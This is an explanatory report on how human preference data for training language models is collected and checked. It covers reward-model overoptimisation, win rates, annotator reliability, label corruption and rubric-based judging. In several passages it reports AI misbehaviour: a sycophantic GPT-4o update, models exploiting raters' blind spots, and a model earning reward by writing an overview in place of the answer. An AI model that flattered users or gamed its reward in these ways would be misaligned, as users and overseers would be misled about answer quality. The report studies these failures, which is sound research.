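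Confidence, length and flattery are probably also easier to change than knowledge of tax law. Lambert's intuition is that reinforcement learning will always favour the objective that is easiest to optimise, and he uses this to explain the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

Approval is even less reliable when users give it before they see an answer's consequences. A user who reads that she owes no tax is pleased with the answer until the tax authority writes to her about the $150,000. *RLHS* (2025) argues that immediate feedback can therefore reward inaccurate answers, and proposes showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they judge. Models trained this way served users' underlying interests better, though the method depends on a realistic simulation.

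A rise in f does not prove that a model has learned to mislead. Suppose half of the wrong tax answers have blatant errors and half have subtle ones, and raters approve 10% of the first group and 70% of the second. The false approval rate is then 40%. If training corrects every blatant error and changes nothing else, accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, and f rises to 70% because only subtle errors remain. A better warning sign is a rise in (1 − c) × f, the share of all answers that are both wrong and approved. It falls from 20% to 17.5% in this benign case but rises from 20% to 30% in the original example.

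### Overoptimised reward models

In RLHF the reward comes from a reward model, which makes errors of its own. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising too hard against one. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the answers with both kinds of reward model. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

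One method of optimisation was best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then followed the curve

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where d measures how far the answers have moved from the model's original ones, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The researchers chose this curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

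Noise causes part of the shortfall. If a proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, only half of any rise in the proxy score reflects a rise in the true score. Such noise slows improvement but cannot reverse it. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the proxy will keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping.

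According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the problem also affects methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, and correcting for length doesn't remove it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their theory, the best attainable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it by about 22%. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted this well, although a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well. Under either formula, ordering more of the same data doesn't let a developer optimise much further.

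Both teams treated a gold model's preferences as the truth, which, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out labellers who choose an answer that only appears to match what they want. When a model exploits flaws in its reward model, people will like its answers less and the approval rate should fall, but when it exploits the people's own blind spots, the approval rate rises. Gao and colleagues recommend collecting fresh feedback during training, which corrects the reward model but not the raters' blind spots.

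### What win rates hide

Developers often report a win rate instead, the share of comparisons in which people choose the new model's answer. Fiedler notes that the same identity applies, with c as the share of comparisons in which the new answer deserves to win. A win rate also depends on the opponent. Beating a poor model 60% of the time may be less impressive than beating a good one 45% of the time. An answer can also win when both are wrong. If two models are each right half the time, independently, both are wrong in a quarter of their comparisons.

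The choice of opponents also affects training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reward model with unlimited data and complete freedom to score each answer would rank answers by their average win rate against the others in the comparison pool, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. Suppose people prefer a blunt answer to a diplomatic one 55% of the time, and that against a third, evasive answer the blunt one wins 60% of the time and the diplomatic one 90%. With equal numbers of each comparison, the blunt answer averages 57.5% and the diplomatic one 67.5%. The reward model would therefore rank the diplomatic answer higher, even though most people prefer the blunt one in a direct comparison. Without the evasive answer in the pool, it would rank the blunt one higher.

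Developers can change the win rate they report by choosing how to count ties. A new model that wins 30 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 50 has a win rate of 60% if the developer drops the ties, 55% if each tie counts as half a win, and 30% if ties count as losses.

A win rate contains almost no information about how strongly users prefer one answer to another. A 50% win rate could mean that nobody cares which answer they get, or that half of the users badly want one and half badly want the other. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases, but two per person can under fairly mild assumptions.

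### Whether comparisons satisfy users on average

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much this missing information could reduce the value users get from a model. In their theory, each user places a value between 0 and 1 on every answer and chooses between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a number β. The larger β is, the more consistently people pick the answer they value more. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value a model could have delivered to the average value delivered by the model the method produces.

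Take β = 5 and two answers to the home-sale question. The long one explains the exception for people who had to move because of work or illness. It is worth 1 to the fifth of users whom the exception covers, and the short answer is worth nothing to them. Everyone else values the short answer at 0.1 and the long one at 0. The first group picks the long answer 99% of the time and the rest pick it 38% of the time, so overall it wins

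0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38 = 0.50

of comparisons. The pooled data show a tie, yet the long answer is worth 0.20 on average and the short one 0.08. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, which is 2.5 here.

RLHF can do much worse. With β still at 5, suppose 97% of users value answer Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0, while the other 3% value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. If nearly all comparisons are against Z, Y wins 3.6% of the time and X only 3.2%. The reward model therefore scores Y above X, although X would win 71% of direct comparisons between them. This does harm only if training can't teach the model to answer Z, which may happen if the model hardly ever wrote Z to begin with, because training penalises drift from its original behaviour. In that case, training steers the model to Y, which has an average value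 of 0.03, instead of X, which has 0.19. In the worst cases of this kind, the distortion grows exponentially with β. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to win at least half its comparisons against any rival within the same distance of the original model, limits the distortion to about β/2.

The bad case relies on comparisons full of answers that the model seldom writes. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens without this mismatch. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, showed that the mismatch causes the exponential loss. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply studies a version of RLHF that caps the reward scores. If the compared answers follow the same distribution as the model's answers before reinforcement learning, this version's distortion is at most a constant times β, and no method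 can improve on that by more than a constant factor. With a mismatch, in a representative range of settings, the distortion grows roughly as β times the logarithm of the mismatch, so a thousandfold mismatch produces about three times as much distortion as a tenfold one.

The reply makes a good case that disagreement among users does not by itself ruin RLHF, but the condition it requires is hard to meet in practice. Developers come close when they collect comparisons of the current model's answers, but may not if they reuse comparisons of another model's answers. Both papers also assume that people tend to choose what is really worth more to them, so neither covers users who prefer a persuasive but wrong answer.

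### When a rise in approval is good evidence

For questions with right answers, a higher output approval rate is good evidence of higher accuracy if the questions and the pool of raters stay the same, and if fresh measurements show that raters have not become more likely to approve mistakes. The approvals must come from people, since a reward model's score can rise while people's opinion of the outputs falls. Win rates are comparable only if the opponent and the treatment of ties are the same both times.

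The first condition is hard to meet when users write their own questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also like answers full of technical detail, so different people judge different kinds of answers. The mix of questions can also shift. If a model earns 90% approval on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, and the share of easy questions grows from half to three quarters, its approval rate rises from 70% to 80% without any change to the model. Randomly assigning users to the old or new model over the same period deals with both problems, though a higher average can still hide a decline in one subject.

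A developer who can't measure the error rates precisely may still be able to limit them. Since t cannot exceed 1,

c ≥ (A − f)/(1 − f)

A 75% approval rate therefore guarantees that most answers are correct only if raters approve fewer than half of the wrong ones. At the 60% false approval rate in the tax example, as few as 37.5% of answers could be correct.

This correction is unnecessary when the aim is simply to please the user, as it may be with tone. The approval rate then directly measures how well the model pleases users, provided that the raters resemble its eventual users and still approve of the answer after they have had time to use it.

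## What developers and data companies report about their methods

How often contributors approve a model's mistakes depends partly on who they are, what instructions they receive and who checks their work. Nearly all public information about this comes from organisations that collect the data, sell it or train models on it. They describe their procedures in some detail, but few have compared models trained on data collected with and without a particular check.

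### The early projects

In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, contributors compared summaries, a narrow task they could learn thoroughly. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI needed judgements on many kinds of requests, and it used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless project, also from 2022, used crowdworkers. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes its interface, in which contributors talked to the model, chose between two replies on an eight-point scale, and could add notes or rate the whole conversation. Anthropic trained the reward model only on which reply the contributor chose.

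In 2023 Meta gathered comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 stages, so contributors could judge answers from recent versions of the model. OpenAI's PRM800K dataset, from the same year, contains judgements of each step in a model's solutions to mathematics problems.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) say that the first general-purpose datasets, from Anthropic and the volunteer project Open Assistant, suffered from simple prompts, answers from a few weak models, and limited checks on contributors. They work at NVIDIA and were introducing a competing dataset, but their criticism matches the direction the field took.

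Some teams replaced the contributors with GPT-4, which was more consistent but introduced its own errors and preferences into the data. NVIDIA kept human contributors for its first HelpSteer dataset, in 2023, but wrote fuller guidelines with examples, gave contributors a training course, and admitted only those who passed trial assignments. It also had people review finished work that software had already checked. For the next version, it asked three to five people to judge each item.

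### Many contributors and a strict filter

HelpSteer3-Preference, released in March 2025, is part of the series that Lambert calls the largest recent release of human comparisons. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and the finished set has 40,476 comparisons. Scale AI recruited and managed the contributors for general questions, science and programming, and the company Translated did so for 13 languages other than English. Science contributors needed a relevant degree, programming contributors needed software engineering experience, and Translated's contributors had to be fluent in the language they judged.

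Each item pairs a real user's prompt with answers from two of 17 models. Three to five people judge it independently. They rate one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or say that neither is valid, and explain their choice in a sentence or two. They may search the web to check facts but may not use language models.

NVIDIA then drops any item for which someone called both answers invalid. For each remaining item, it keeps the three judgements that agree most closely, and drops the item if those three are more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3. The label is the rounded average of the three. NVIDIA leaves out ties when it trains reward models.

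The finished data have a weighted kappa of 0.89. Wang and colleagues call this strong reliability and attribute it to recruitment, quality control and the filtering. However, the filtering alone could produce such a figure. The scale has no zero, so among any five judgements at least three favour the same answer, and judgements on the same side are never more than two points apart. An item with five valid judgements therefore always passes the disagreement test.

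Suppose five people choose at random on every item. After filtering, two judgements of the same item differ by an average of 1.03 when squared, and two judgements taken from different items differ by 9.30. Weighted kappa is then

kappa = 1 − 1.03/9.30 = 0.89

which is the figure NVIDIA reports. (It would be 0.82 if the two "slightly better" options counted as one step apart instead of two.) Items with only three judgements face a real test, since random choices would pass 28% of the time. Agreement among all the judgements before filtering would say much more about the contributors.

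Reward models trained on the choices of NVIDIA's contributors work well, so the contributors were certainly not choosing at random. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers correct answers to subtly wrong ones, the best model trained on part of the new data scored 82.4%. The same starting model scored 77.3% when trained on NVIDIA's previous dataset and 73.6% when trained on a dataset from the Chinese company Skywork. This is good evidence for the data as a whole, but it can't separate the filter's effect from that of the recruitment or the prompts.

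NVIDIA told its programmers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their judgements scored 54.8% on a programming test that measures only correctness, little better than chance. Wang and colleagues suspect that the instructions caused the low score. More data didn't always help. A reward model trained on all the data scored 78.5% on RM-Bench, lower than one trained only on the multilingual part and another trained only on the English parts.

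Scale AI's contributors tended to rate one answer clearly better, while Translated's more often chose "slightly better" on the same scale. The companies may have trained their contributors differently, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers. A buyer who merged the two datasets without noticing this could mistake a company's rating conventions for the strength of its contributors' preferences.

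### Dividing the work between people and models

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with 40 million comparisons published by other groups. Language models had written prompts or answers in more than 99% of them. That was too many comparisons to recheck by hand, so the team had people check a small share and used the results to guide language models in checking the rest.

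Language models first write a description of each comparison, which includes the type of task, how objective and how controversial it is, a list of what the user would want, and a guideline for judging that pair. A contributor corrects the description and then chooses the better answer. Contributors must use a search engine when a choice depends on facts, and must have a model run any code. They may consult AI assistants but may not let them make the decision.

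The team tested a reward model on the human-checked comparisons and used the results to choose what to label next. For each comparison the model got wrong, the system retrieved up to eight similar ones from the unchecked pool. When the model chose correctly with confidence p, the limit was 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is one comparison at 90% confidence and four at 55%. Several language models then labeled the new comparisons, using similar human-checked ones as examples. The team ran this cycle eight times and accumulated about a million comparisons.

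No person checked the other tens of millions of comparisons. Liu and colleagues kept those whose labels matched the predictions of the best reward model from the first stage, and used language models to judge most of the rest. A reward model trained only on human-checked data provided a further test. This process kept 26 million comparisons and rejected 14 million, many of which had the winner and loser reversed. When the researchers swapped the labels on the rejected comparisons and added them to the training data, their reward model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

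Unusually, the team also tested parts of its procedure separately. It began with a reward model that scored 71.0 and had the same contributors check three similar batches of comparisons under different conditions.

| What contributors had | Change in the reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | +0.4 |
| The same, plus the AI-written description and guideline | +1.1 |
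| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | +3.2 |

Reward models trained on the batches beforehand differed by up to 0.6 points, so the apparent 0.7-point gain from the AI-written guideline could be mostly due to chance. The further 2.1-point gain from the full protocol is less likely to be due to chance. In a related experiment, checking by people raised the score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for checking by language models alone.

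These results suggest that a contributor's unaided opinion is worth little, and that most of the value comes from looking things up. For example, an accountant judging an answer about a home sale might check the residence requirement instead of picking the answer that reads better. But the experiment added search engines and AI assistants together, so it can't show whether NVIDIA's contributors, who may search but not consult a model, would benefit from using one.

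Liu and colleagues could run these tests only on the first of the eight cycles, and they scored reward models, not assistants trained with them. They also concede that contributors who must follow a guideline written for each comparison will be more consistent, but that the data may lose preferences that only a minority holds.

### Calibrating specialists

A project that needs judgements on tax law can't recruit 6,400 people, because few are qualified and those few are expensive. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for such cases in *Thomson*. Thomson is a family of models that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and journalistic work, and the company uses the expert labels from this procedure to check its AI judges.

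The project first matches people to narrow specialities, since a good securities lawyer may be no help with a tax question. It drafts the guideline with a language model, then revises it by hand against a list of eight common faults, such as ambiguous definitions and missing edge cases. A model then searches for any faults that remain. The list comes from earlier research, which found at least one of these faults in 77% of the guidelines examined.

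The specialists then label a small calibration batch of deliberately chosen awkward cases without consulting one another. Afterwards they discuss their disagreements and amend the guideline. Two accountants might disagree about an answer to the home-sale question because one assumes that the couple may have had to move for work. Their discussion would show that both know the law, and that the guideline needs a rule for questions that don't give the reason for a sale.

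The specialists label the full set only after this, again independently. The project measures agreement and sends back only the disputed items. If two people still can't agree, a neutral expert decides. The resulting label stands, even if most people first chose a different one.

Discussion can correct errors that a majority vote would keep. If two accountants have forgotten the residence requirement and one remembers it, she would lose a vote, but in a discussion she can cite the rule. But a confident colleague can also talk the others into a mistake. The independent first round at least records what each person thought beforehand, and the neutral expert keeps the most persistent person from deciding the outcome. The procedure is weakest when everyone makes the same error, because nobody disputes the item and it is never returned for discussion.

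Chen and colleagues say the most common cause of low agreement is skipping the calibration round. That is plausible, but their description of the procedure includes no agreement figures from before and after calibration.

People who have just settled an item together will naturally agree on it, so their agreement on that item doesn't show whether the discussion helped. For *FREA* (2026), a benchmark of whether proposed chemical reactions are feasible, two chemistry specialists labelled 50 proposals, discussed their disagreements and amended the guideline. The benchmark includes 41 of those proposals, but its agreement analysis covers only the 759 that the specialists later labelled without seeing each other's answers.

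For training data, Thomson Reuters used its specialists more as editors. They asked an early model questions on subjects from medicine to disputed history, then corrected or rewrote its answers to follow a written constitution. Each comparison paired the revised answer with the original. Language models produced much of the remaining preference data from documents that practitioners had already written. A model wrote a question that a document answered, other models tried to answer it, and an AI judge used the document to pick the better answer. No practitioner took part at that stage, so errors in the questions could get through.

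### Scale AI's layers of review

Scale AI, which supplied most of NVIDIA's contributors, said in June 2026 that it reviews each item, each dataset and each contributor.

Scale AI's system, Archie, uses AI agents to check each item and leaves edge cases to people. For harder work, the agents can search the web, use other tools or debate one another. Scale AI tunes their instructions automatically against a set of ideal examples, and says it requires the agents to match expert reviewers before it deploys them. This is sensible, but it also limits what the agents are likely to catch, because agents tuned to agree with reviewers who overlook the residence requirement will probably overlook it too.

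The dataset review checks for faults that can't be seen in any single item. For example, a thousand correct questions about selling a house would teach a model little about payroll tax. Scale AI measures how varied, realistic, difficult and repetitive a dataset is, and whether a model could earn rewards without learning the task. It combines the results into a score meant to predict how much the data will help the customer's model. The company doesn't say how often these predictions have been right, though its customers must have the evidence.

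Scale AI checks contributors for text that a language model probably wrote, suspicious activity patterns, and gibberish, which is a reasonable precaution given its earlier trouble with spam. Another model matches contributors to projects based on their background and previous work. A computer science graduate might start by judging simple code and move on to more complex projects after showing skill.

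Scale AI says this system makes its 97% acceptance rate possible, but it doesn't say who inspects the deliveries. A tax accountant might reject an item that a project manager would pass. Nor does it say how many items the customer reads, which matters a great deal:

share rejected = share of items that are bad × share inspected × share of bad items that inspectors catch

If customers read everything and catch every fault, a 3% rejection rate means that 3% of the items are bad. If they read one item in five and catch half of the faults, it means that 30% are bad. (This assumes that unread items count as accepted, a point Scale AI leaves open.)

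Scale AI also does not report the standard behind its acceptance rate. Customers accept items that meet the agreed rules, so loose rules produce a high rate. Because the company reports one figure for all its work, outsiders cannot tell whether customers apply the same rules to simple rankings as to hard agentic tasks.

The acceptance rate doesn't measure whether the data improved a model. Lambert says buyers hope to see a visible improvement by the fourth or fifth week of a typical six-week contract. A dataset could fail to produce that improvement even if every item were accepted. He thinks buyers probably waste millions of dollars on data that never reach their final models. Scale AI says its data have helped make new frontier models noticeably better, but it publishes no comparison of a model trained with and without the data.

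The 97% may still be accurate. A customer who inspects every batch the same way could learn a lot from a fall to 90%.

### Which checks developers have tested on a model

Apart from Skywork's experiments, most published tests cover whole datasets or finished systems. A careful example is *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), for which seven specialists in fields such as Islamic ethics, theology and law spent about a year producing 2,800 demonstrations and 5,400 comparisons in Arabic and English. They worked in three independent groups, each led by a scholar with more than 15 years' experience who reviewed the results. They kept a question only if at least one of three models had answered it unacceptably.

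The team then trained models with and without the new data, and experts compared the answers to 150 fresh questions without knowing which model had written them. The experts preferred the model trained on the demonstrations in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. Adding the comparisons made much less difference. The experts preferred the model trained on both kinds of data in 28.0% of judgements and the one trained on demonstrations alone in 20.9%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.166). The comparisons had set curated answers against answers that the specialists had rejected, so they may have added little to what the model had learned from the demonstrations. Sencar and colleagues showed that the demonstrations improved the model's answers, but they didn't test whether the senior scholars' review or the independent groups had made the demonstrations better.

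Thomson Reuters also had 35 attorney editors test its finished system. They wrote 3,035 tasks, about two thirds of them legal, and compared answers without knowing their source. On the legal tasks, they preferred Thomson's system to each of five competitors in 54% to 64% of comparisons and preferred the competitor in 26% to 33%. But Thomson's system had specialised legal research tools that its competitors lacked, so these results don't show how well the labelling procedure worked. The attorneys also rated each answer separately on a 100-point scale. Thomson's system scored 5 to 10 points higher than its competitors for completeness but within 2.4 points of them for legal soundness, so the preference doesn't seem to come mainly from sounder legal answers.

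Developers' accounts are most useful when they describe a procedure exactly enough for others to examine it. The effect of NVIDIA's filter can be worked out only because NVIDIA reported more than the kappa. These accounts are weaker evidence of what happened in practice. NVIDIA banned the use of language models, but contributors working at home could have broken the rule unnoticed. Data companies' commercial claims require even more caution. Lambert reports that some data companies delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action, and that others advertised customers they had never worked with.

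*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of AI judges, shows a simple way to make developers' accounts of their methods more credible. Its 46 contractors had at least a bachelor's degree in the subject they graded, and three of them judged each comparison. A separate team handled quality control and could not exclude anyone for reasons involving the metrics under study. The team excluded one further person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%.

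A developer could do the same with training data by restoring the discarded items and training again. Liu and colleagues did something close to this with an early version of their dataset. Training on 12 million extra, unchecked comparisons produced a reward model no better than the one they started with.

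## Experiments on how contributors judge answers

Developers rarely report how their data would have changed if contributors had worked differently. Some researchers have tested this by changing the question, the format or the labels and measuring the result.

### Choices swapped in secret

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 people through Prolific with approval rates of at least 95% and gave each of them 20 comparisons. After each of ten comparisons, the next page showed the answer the person had chosen and asked for a reason, but in four of the ten cases it secretly showed the rejected answer instead. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

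One participant chose an answer that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page swapped in the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap choice blindness. In earlier experiments with pictures of faces, people missed 87% of swaps.

The result doesn't mean the original choices were random. After about a third of the swaps, the reason people gave still fitted the answer they had originally chosen. Some people may also have noticed a swap without saying so at the time, since nine who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

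The experiment gives better grounds for doubting written reasons. After 21% of the swaps, people justified the answer they hadn't chosen by pointing to things that only it contained. When people didn't notice a swap, their reasons were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write. NVIDIA asks its contributors to explain their choices, but a plausible explanation is weak evidence that someone chose carefully. However, professional tools often keep both answers on screen, which would make a swap easier to spot.

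Wu also tried a version of the trick on 15 language models. Most of them almost always corrected a false statement about which answer they had preferred, though some did so mainly by rereading their own reasons. When Wu removed the reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. The models were much worse at resisting pressure. When Wu described their choice correctly but said the other answer was much better, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

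### Corrupted labels

In a separate experiment, Wu measured how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu took about 161,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless project, swapped the winner and loser in a random share of them, and trained two small reward models on the result, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion). The main measure was the reward margin, the average score of the preferred answers minus that of the rejected ones, on test comparisons with unswapped labels.

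The margin halved when Wu corrupted about 16% of the labels for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Ordinary accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the preferred answer scores higher, fell by only 0.9 points at 10% corruption and by 4.5 points at 30%.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains why the two measures separate. If people choose an answer with probability p and someone swaps a share s of the labels, the answer wins in the data with probability

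s + (1 − 2s) × p

In the home-sale example, the correct answer scored 1.5 more than the tempting one, which corresponds to a win rate of 82%. Swapping 10% of the labels lowers the win rate to 75% and the fitted score difference to 1.12. Swapping 30% lowers them to 63% and 0.52. The difference has then shrunk by about two thirds, but the correct answer still scores higher, so accuracy on this pair is unchanged.

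A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful, because a developer could multiply all the scores by a constant. Wu therefore also tested best-of-n selection, in which a reward model picked from up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen answers with the reward model trained on clean labels. The benefit of picking shrank as corruption rose, and disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Even then, the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it got more answers to pick from, like the proxy scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

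Errors did the most damage on close pairs. Swapping only the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins almost eliminated the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a correctly labelled comparison moves the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the other choice. This probability is 0.18 when the two answers are 1.5 points apart and 0.50 when they are level. Clear pairs probably also contain more redundant information, so the model can still learn from the remaining comparisons that a rude answer is bad, whereas few other comparisons show the same fine distinction.

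Reversing every close pair creates more errors than ordinary confusion would, though, because a contributor who can't tell two answers apart will still be right about half the time.

The reward models were also much smaller than those developers use, which typically have at least 7 billion parameters. Gemma tolerated more corruption than DeBERTa, so larger models may tolerate more still. The comparisons date from 2022 and contained many errors before Wu swapped anything. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the contributors only about 63% of the time, which implies that each group was wrong about a quarter of the time if both were equally accurate and made independent errors.

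### Comparisons against rubrics

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts judge better by comparing answers or by scoring them against a rubric. The study recruited 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. Each lawyer alternated between the two formats, comparing three answers in pairs for one task, then scoring each of three answers for the next task with a rubric that legal experts had written for it. This produced 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 rubric scores.

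To know the quality of the answers in advance, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to make each one "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including depth, precision and completeness. They pooled the lawyers' judgements on each task and calculated the rank correlation with the intended order, which is 1 if the orders match and −1 if they are reversed. The correlation averaged 0.908 when the lawyers compared answers and 0.150 when they scored them with rubrics. A typical comparison took 1.9 minutes and a typical rubric score took 4.7.

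Pooling judgements makes the gap between comparisons and rubric scores look larger than it is for a single judgement. Contributors picked the intended winner in 66.9% of individual comparisons, while rubric scores put a pair in the intended order 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The researchers had about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels on each task. If 17 judgements are independent and each is right 67% of the time, the majority is right 93% of the time. A developer who collects only one to three judgements per item should expect a gap closer to the one for single judgements.

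The rubrics rarely distinguished between the answers. When the researchers compared scores on individual criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. An excellent answer earned more points than a good one in 13% of cases and fewer in 11%. Other rubrics might have done better.

The larger problem is that the model wrote longer answers when told to write better ones. The intended winner was the longer answer in 99.3% of pairs, so a lawyer could have scored almost perfectly by always picking the longer answer.

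Yang and colleagues tested this by asking 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again, after replacing the weaker answer with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and nothing else changed, then

length effect = (70.3 − 43.7)/2 = 13.3 points

remaining advantage = (70.3 + 43.7)/2 − 50 = 7.0 points

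At equal length, excellent answers would therefore win about 57% of comparisons. That is not much better than the 54% with rubrics, but the lawyers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so the two figures aren't fairly comparable. Some of the length effect may reflect real quality, because a longer legal analysis can cover more exceptions.

The choices of the most experienced lawyers are another reason to doubt the intended order. Those with at least 20 years in practice picked the intended winner 56% of the time, compared with 74% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, but they may have had a different idea of quality from the one in the prompt.

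Comparing answers doesn't always produce more agreement than rating them. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of answers, with two students assigned to each pair. The students rated each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.40 for the direct choices and 0.38 for the preferences implied by the ratings.

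However, a student's ratings and direct choice implied the same verdict only 60% of the time. Some of the mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency, which can't be ruled out because no student repeated the same format. The pairs that caused strong disagreement in each format overlapped by only about a quarter, so whether an item is hard to judge depends partly on how the researcher asks the question.

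### Human-written against model-written rubrics

A rubric can also help contributors choose between two answers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, had experts write short lists of yes-or-no criteria for 1,147 comparisons. The experts saw only the prompts, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to a particular answer. Two people then judged 100 of the comparisons with the experts' rubrics and with rubrics written by Google's Gemini. They picked the better answer 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics and 61% with Gemini's, where guessing would give 50%. The gap was similar when Gemini judged the same comparisons, at 83% and 54%.

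One prompt asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The expert's rubric required the answer to point out the omission and ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed a rate of 3%.

Zhang and colleagues tested five ways of generating rubrics with language models. The methods recovered 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and more than half of the criteria each method produced matched none of the experts'. Generating more criteria didn't help. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller version of Gemini 3, judged 75% of comparisons correctly with two randomly chosen expert criteria, compared with 58% with a full rubric of its own.

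The test with people was small, and nobody judged the comparisons without a rubric, so it can't show whether Gemini's rubrics made people less accurate than having no rubric. The researchers also tested seven model judges without a rubric. Rubrics the judges wrote themselves improved their accuracy by 2 to 19 points, and the experts' rubrics added another 22 to 28.

The choice of comparisons also matters. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept difficult ones, including pairs in which the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident. The longer answer in these pairs was often the worse one, whereas in the lawyers' original comparisons it was nearly always the one intended to be better. The two results are therefore compatible, since a quick overall impression works well when good answers also look good, and explicit criteria help most when appearance is misleading.

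Model-written rubrics have been improving. *RubricBench* tested models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models captured the general intent of medical rubrics but missed much of the clinical detail, and that showing them human-written rubrics for similar questions helped. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) generates several rubrics, keeps the one that best separates a set of sample answers, then adds missing criteria and removes shallow ones. Scores from its rubrics matched those from expert rubrics 9% more closely than scores from the best competing method did. This lead over other automatic methods doesn't establish that the rubrics are as good as an expert's. Tkachenko and colleagues work at Handshake AI, a data company.

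### Which format trains better models

A format that helps people judge answers may not produce the best reward for training. The most direct evidence for rubrics is *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), which Yang and colleagues cite as reporting that models trained with checklists followed instructions better than those trained with reward models learned from preferences. Language models wrote the checklists, so this does not test rubrics written by contributors. In early runs, the trained model sometimes earned points by writing an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself.

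Other studies measure how well the judge picks the better answer. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), a rubric-based reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 70.1 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 61.7 for the best competitor of similar size. *Open Rubric System* (2026) outscored a Skywork reward model built on the same 8-billion-parameter model, even though Skywork had trained its version on 26 million comparisons. These are large advantages, but a reward model that scores well on a benchmark may still have flaws that training will exploit.

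Two further studies did train models, but they compared rubrics with an AI judge's overall score, so they provide little evidence about human comparisons. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reported gains from rubrics in medicine and science. *ARES* (2026) kept the training questions and method the same and changed only the reward. Rubrics written for each question gave the best average results, but a single general rubric did better on health and writing tests.

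It isn't clear that outside experts should write the rubrics used in training. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trained a model on fixed rubrics from an outside source, which raised its scores on a health benchmark but lowered them on three others. Rubrics generated by a copy of the model worked better overall. The proposed explanation is that a model learns more easily from such criteria. If so, part of these rubrics' advantage is unrelated to how accurately they describe good work.

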